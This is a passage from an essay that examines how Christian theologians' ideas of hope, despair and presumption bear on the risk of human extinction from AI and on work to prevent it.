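The resemblance is imperfect, because Aquinas was writing about salvation. A Christian could be sure that AI will kill everyone and still trust God for eternal life. Aquinas comes closer when he says that nobody can trust God's help too much, but that people can overestimate what they are able to obtain, or despair of things they could achieve. On that view, a campaigner who says that no treaty on AI could be enforced has not despaired if she is right. Christians therefore cannot dismiss Christiano's estimates as despair merely because they are high.

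A believer can trust a promise that God has really made without presuming, but she presumes if she expects the promised good and refuses to do her part. A theologian interviewed by Crux (2017) says that presumption includes treating justice and mercy as optional for people seeking eternal life.

Poor odds are not a good reason to give up. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of AI killing everyone from 95% to 94%. In a world of eight billion people, the law would save 80 million lives on average, as many as one that cut the chance from 2% to 1%. Aquinas's condition that the good must be possible is therefore enough to justify effort, even when the good is unlikely.

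### Moltmann and discontent

The German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann, who had survived the bombing of Hamburg as a teenager, complained in *Theology of Hope* (1964) that churches had treated the last things as an appendix to their teaching, with no bearing on life before the last day. He wrote the book partly in response to the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, who had described a hope for the world that did not involve God.

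Moltmann thought that Christian hope "causes not rest but unrest". God contradicted death by raising Jesus, so anyone who expects God to renew the world cannot be content with a world that tolerates death and injustice. Richard Bauckham, introducing Moltmann's work for Fortress Press, says that this hope has nothing in common with "the complacent optimism of the successful".

Moltmann borrowed an account of despair and presumption from the Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper. People who presume act as if God had already fulfilled their hopes, and people who despair act as if he never would. Both claim to know the outcome too early. This account fits AI better than Aquinas's because it covers anyone who treats the future as settled, whatever they believe about salvation.

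Moltmann also thought that theologians paid too much attention to pride. In his view, people sin at least as often through timidity and weariness, by failing to do the good that God asks of them. Riedener's argument from pride applies mainly to the companies that build dangerous systems, while Moltmann's argument about timidity applies to officials who see the danger and find it easier to do nothing.

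In *The Coming of God* (1995), Moltmann wrote that humanity has lived in an end-time since Hiroshima, because it can now destroy itself at any moment. He called this danger "exterminism" and objected to describing nuclear war as an apocalypse, because doing so blames God for a human crime. *God and the Nuclear Catastrophe*, a 1988 article in *Pacifica*, likewise denies that nuclear annihilation would have any apocalyptic meaning, and sets against it the protest of those who hope in God. In *On a culture of life in the dangers of this time* (2013), Moltmann describes how people repress their fear of nuclear weapons and live as if the danger had gone. The World Council of Churches' *50 years after Theology of Hope, Jürgen Moltmann's vision continues to inspire* reports that he was still using the words "if our world is to survive".

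Late in his life Moltmann said it was good that nobody knows whether humanity will survive, because people who knew the answer, either way, would do nothing. Paul is a counterexample, since he knew that everyone would survive the shipwreck and still warned the centurion. But Moltmann may be right about most people.

Moltmann's claim that hope makes people restless is hard to test. If someone who trusts in the resurrection remains content with the world, he can say that she does not have real hope. In that case he has explained what Christians ought to feel, but not whether their beliefs make them act. The evidence on that from surveys of end-times belief is mixed.

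### Benedict XVI on progress

Benedict XVI (2007), in *Spe Salvi*, an encyclical on hope, blames modern people for expecting from science what Christians had expected from God. He traces this faith in progress to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who thought science could restore the dominion over creation that humanity lost in Eden. Benedict cites the German philosopher Theodor Adorno's remark that progress has led from the sling to the atom bomb. He argues that technical knowledge accumulates, but each generation makes its moral choices afresh and may reject what earlier ones learned. He concludes that nobody can honestly promise a better world that is guaranteed to last, and that science can destroy humanity unless something outside it gives it direction.

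Laws and institutions preserve some moral progress, as the abolition of legal slavery shows, but Benedict is right that later generations can undo that progress. If the ability to build dangerous AI spreads but the will to restrain it does not, an international agreement would need constant renewal.

He also says that any structure which irrevocably guaranteed a good world would take away human freedom, and so would not be good. This is a serious objection to the hope that a benevolent superintelligence might one day run the world well for ever, but not to permanent protection against extinction, which would leave people free to make mistakes about everything else.

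Benedict distinguishes lesser hopes, such as a career or a better society, from the great hope, which is God. The lesser hopes are worth pursuing, but they cannot be enough, partly because people who work for a better world may not live to see it. The great hope can survive even "a breakdown in matters of historic importance". He still expects Christians to struggle against what Immanuel Kant called the "perverse end" of all things, a reign of fear and self-interest, and thinks the effort makes sense "even if outwardly we achieve nothing".

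Moltmann and Benedict agree that hope should make people act, but they relate it to the earth differently. Moltmann sees in the resurrection "the future of the very earth on which his cross stands", so human extinction would be an attack on what he hopes for. Benedict separates God's kingdom from anything people build. Human extinction would threaten his hope less, which leaves it more open to the charge that it makes humanity's survival matter little.

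### Whether hope weakens effort

If Christians can keep their hope even if everyone dies, a critic may ask what they hope for in this world. The critic may also doubt that they will work as hard as people who think everything depends on success. Kaufman refused to consider life after death for much the same reason.

Aquinas answers the first point by letting people hope for earthly goods as well as for heaven. A mother who trusts God for eternal life can also hope that her child will recover, and she will grieve if the child dies. Christians can likewise hope that humanity will survive and count its extinction as a terrible loss. But this hope is not evidence about how likely survival is, and a believer who lowers her estimate of the danger because of it has turned hope back into optimism.

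Aquinas held that hope helps people to act. According to Catholic Treasury Network, it gives their action "intensity and earnestness", because difficulty holds a person's attention and the belief that success is possible keeps her from slackening. This explains why people who hope to prevent a catastrophe work harder to prevent it, but not why people who hope for heaven would do so. Aquinas's view of presumption connects the two, since a person who expects heaven while neglecting her neighbours is presuming. On his account, someone who could help to save lives and does not bother puts her own hope at risk.

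Benedict replies that without the great hope, work for the future either wears people out or makes them fanatical. Some campaigners burn out, but many unbelievers persevere. Bertrand Russell, who did not believe in God or an afterlife, went to prison in 1961, at 89, for his part in the campaign against nuclear weapons.

The belief that action makes sense even if it achieves nothing can keep people going after a defeat, but it can also give them an excuse not to check whether their work does any good. A doctor who can bear to lose a patient is more useful than one who cannot, as long as she still wants the treatment to work. Christians who act out of love for the people in danger likewise have reason to care whether their work helps those people.

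### Hope in recent writing on AI

Jon Askonas, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America, applied Pieper's ideas to AI in *Building a Future in the Face of the Apocalypse*, published in Comment in autumn 2024. He argues that modern visions of utopia and doom are pieces of the Christian story detached from the rest of it. The "singularity", for example, in which a godlike AI makes people immortal, resembles the return of Christ. Without trust in God, he says, such stories paralyse people, because nothing they do ever seems enough. He contrasts this with the Christians of 1260, when the king of France attended the consecration of Chartres Cathedral even though followers of the abbot Joachim of Fiore expected the age to end that year.

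Cathedral building is weak evidence that religious hope makes people act while secular fear stops them. Researchers who expect an AI catastrophe have founded organisations, written laws and resigned from well-paid jobs. Askonas himself points out that people on hurricane coasts prepare better when they are more certain of the forecast, which suggests that a credible warning can lead people to act as well as paralyse them.

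Askonas writes that Christians believe "we do not have the power to end the world". He may mean that people cannot cause their own extinction, which is the guarantee view, or only that God decides how history ends, which, like Baker's view, leaves extinction possible. He does not offer hope in place of a guarantee.

He also asks Christians to resist "AI safetyism", which he groups with extreme Christian nationalism and degrowth socialism as politics infected by apocalyptic thinking. He seems to be objecting to extraordinary measures, such as global control of technology. But he quotes with approval Pieper's advice to create order in the world by "prophylactic and curative action". Testing a dangerous system before its release is preventive action of this kind, so it is hard to see why a hopeful Christian would object to it.

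In September 2025 Nathan Leamer, who runs a consulting firm in Washington, discussed the essay in *Building hope in the age of AI*, an article in WORLD. He quotes Askonas on trusting God as the author of history, then describes what AI can do for churches, including one in Virginia that translates its services into nearly 20 languages. These are real benefits, but Leamer says nothing about preventing a catastrophe, and his subject has shifted from hope for a difficult good to optimism about a useful tool.

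An essay from The Gospel Coalition sorts predictions about AI into "doomers", "boomers" and "scoffers". Its example of a boomer is Sam Altman, who has imagined housing, food and education halving in price every two years. Its example of a scoffer is the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The essay recommends "poise, hope, and realism" but does not explain what Christians should hope for if the doomers are right. It compares Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the extinction risk with a man's lifetime risk of sudden cardiac arrest, and men who face that risk can hope to live while still taking blood-pressure pills.

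In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuelson (2020) rejected fear, naïve optimism and apathy in favour of staying alert. But he took for granted that AI will remain a tool, which is harder to assume after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters names extinction by superintelligence as one of two great dangers. He doesn't discuss hope at length, but he signed the evangelical leaders' letter to Trump and urges theologians to support secular work on safeguards. These efforts are closer to Moltmann's idea of hope than much of the writing that uses the word.

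### Wygnański on secular hope

In a talk for Effective Altruism for Christians, Wygnański argues that Christian hope can motivate people to make sacrifices for distant generations, which is difficult to do with secular hope. He says that people who make such sacrifices must accept a moral standard that requires them, see a chance to act and feel moved to act. His example is London in the 1850s. Members of Parliament knew that a clean river was worth having and had the power to pay for one, but the stench from the Thames outside their windows moved them to act, and later generations benefited.

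Wygnański thinks secular longtermists have a problem, because if the universe has no purpose and people choose their own, helping the future earns only "bonus points". In his 2024 article, he develops Ratzinger's comparison of a perfect future society with the fruit that Tantalus could never reach in the Greek myth, because the people who work for such a society never enjoy it. Christians, however, do not see eternity as a later period of time. They believe that God is present now and that his love includes people not yet born, which gives them a reason to care about those people today.

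Wygnański admits that secular writers have proposed reasons that also motivate people in the present. People may be grateful to earlier generations and want to pass on the benefit. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do now matters to them only because they assume that humanity will continue. This seems to be exactly the kind of reason Wygnański says is needed, and an atheist can accept it. People may also not need such reasons to act on the danger from AI, because those who fear that it could kill them within a few years can act out of self-interest. Wygnański's argument matters more for sustaining restraint that requires sacrifice after the immediate fear has passed.

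Wygnański offers no data, and the existing evidence gives him little support. Most effective altruists are not religious, yet many of them give money to protect future generations. The Christians in Hautala's survey were least willing to give to people in later centuries. Wygnański could reply that few of them had thought about hope the way Ratzinger did.

Researchers could test that reply by adapting the experiment with sermons, so that Christians read Ratzinger's argument, Scheffler's argument or a text on another subject. They would then say whether people owe anything to distant generations, and divide real money between themselves and a fund for people born a century from now. Wygnański's theory predicts that those who read Ratzinger would give the most. If they agreed more strongly with the principle but gave no more money, Christian hope would have failed at the same step as secular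 hope. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers should also repeat the offer some months later, because protecting the future takes more than one sacrifice.
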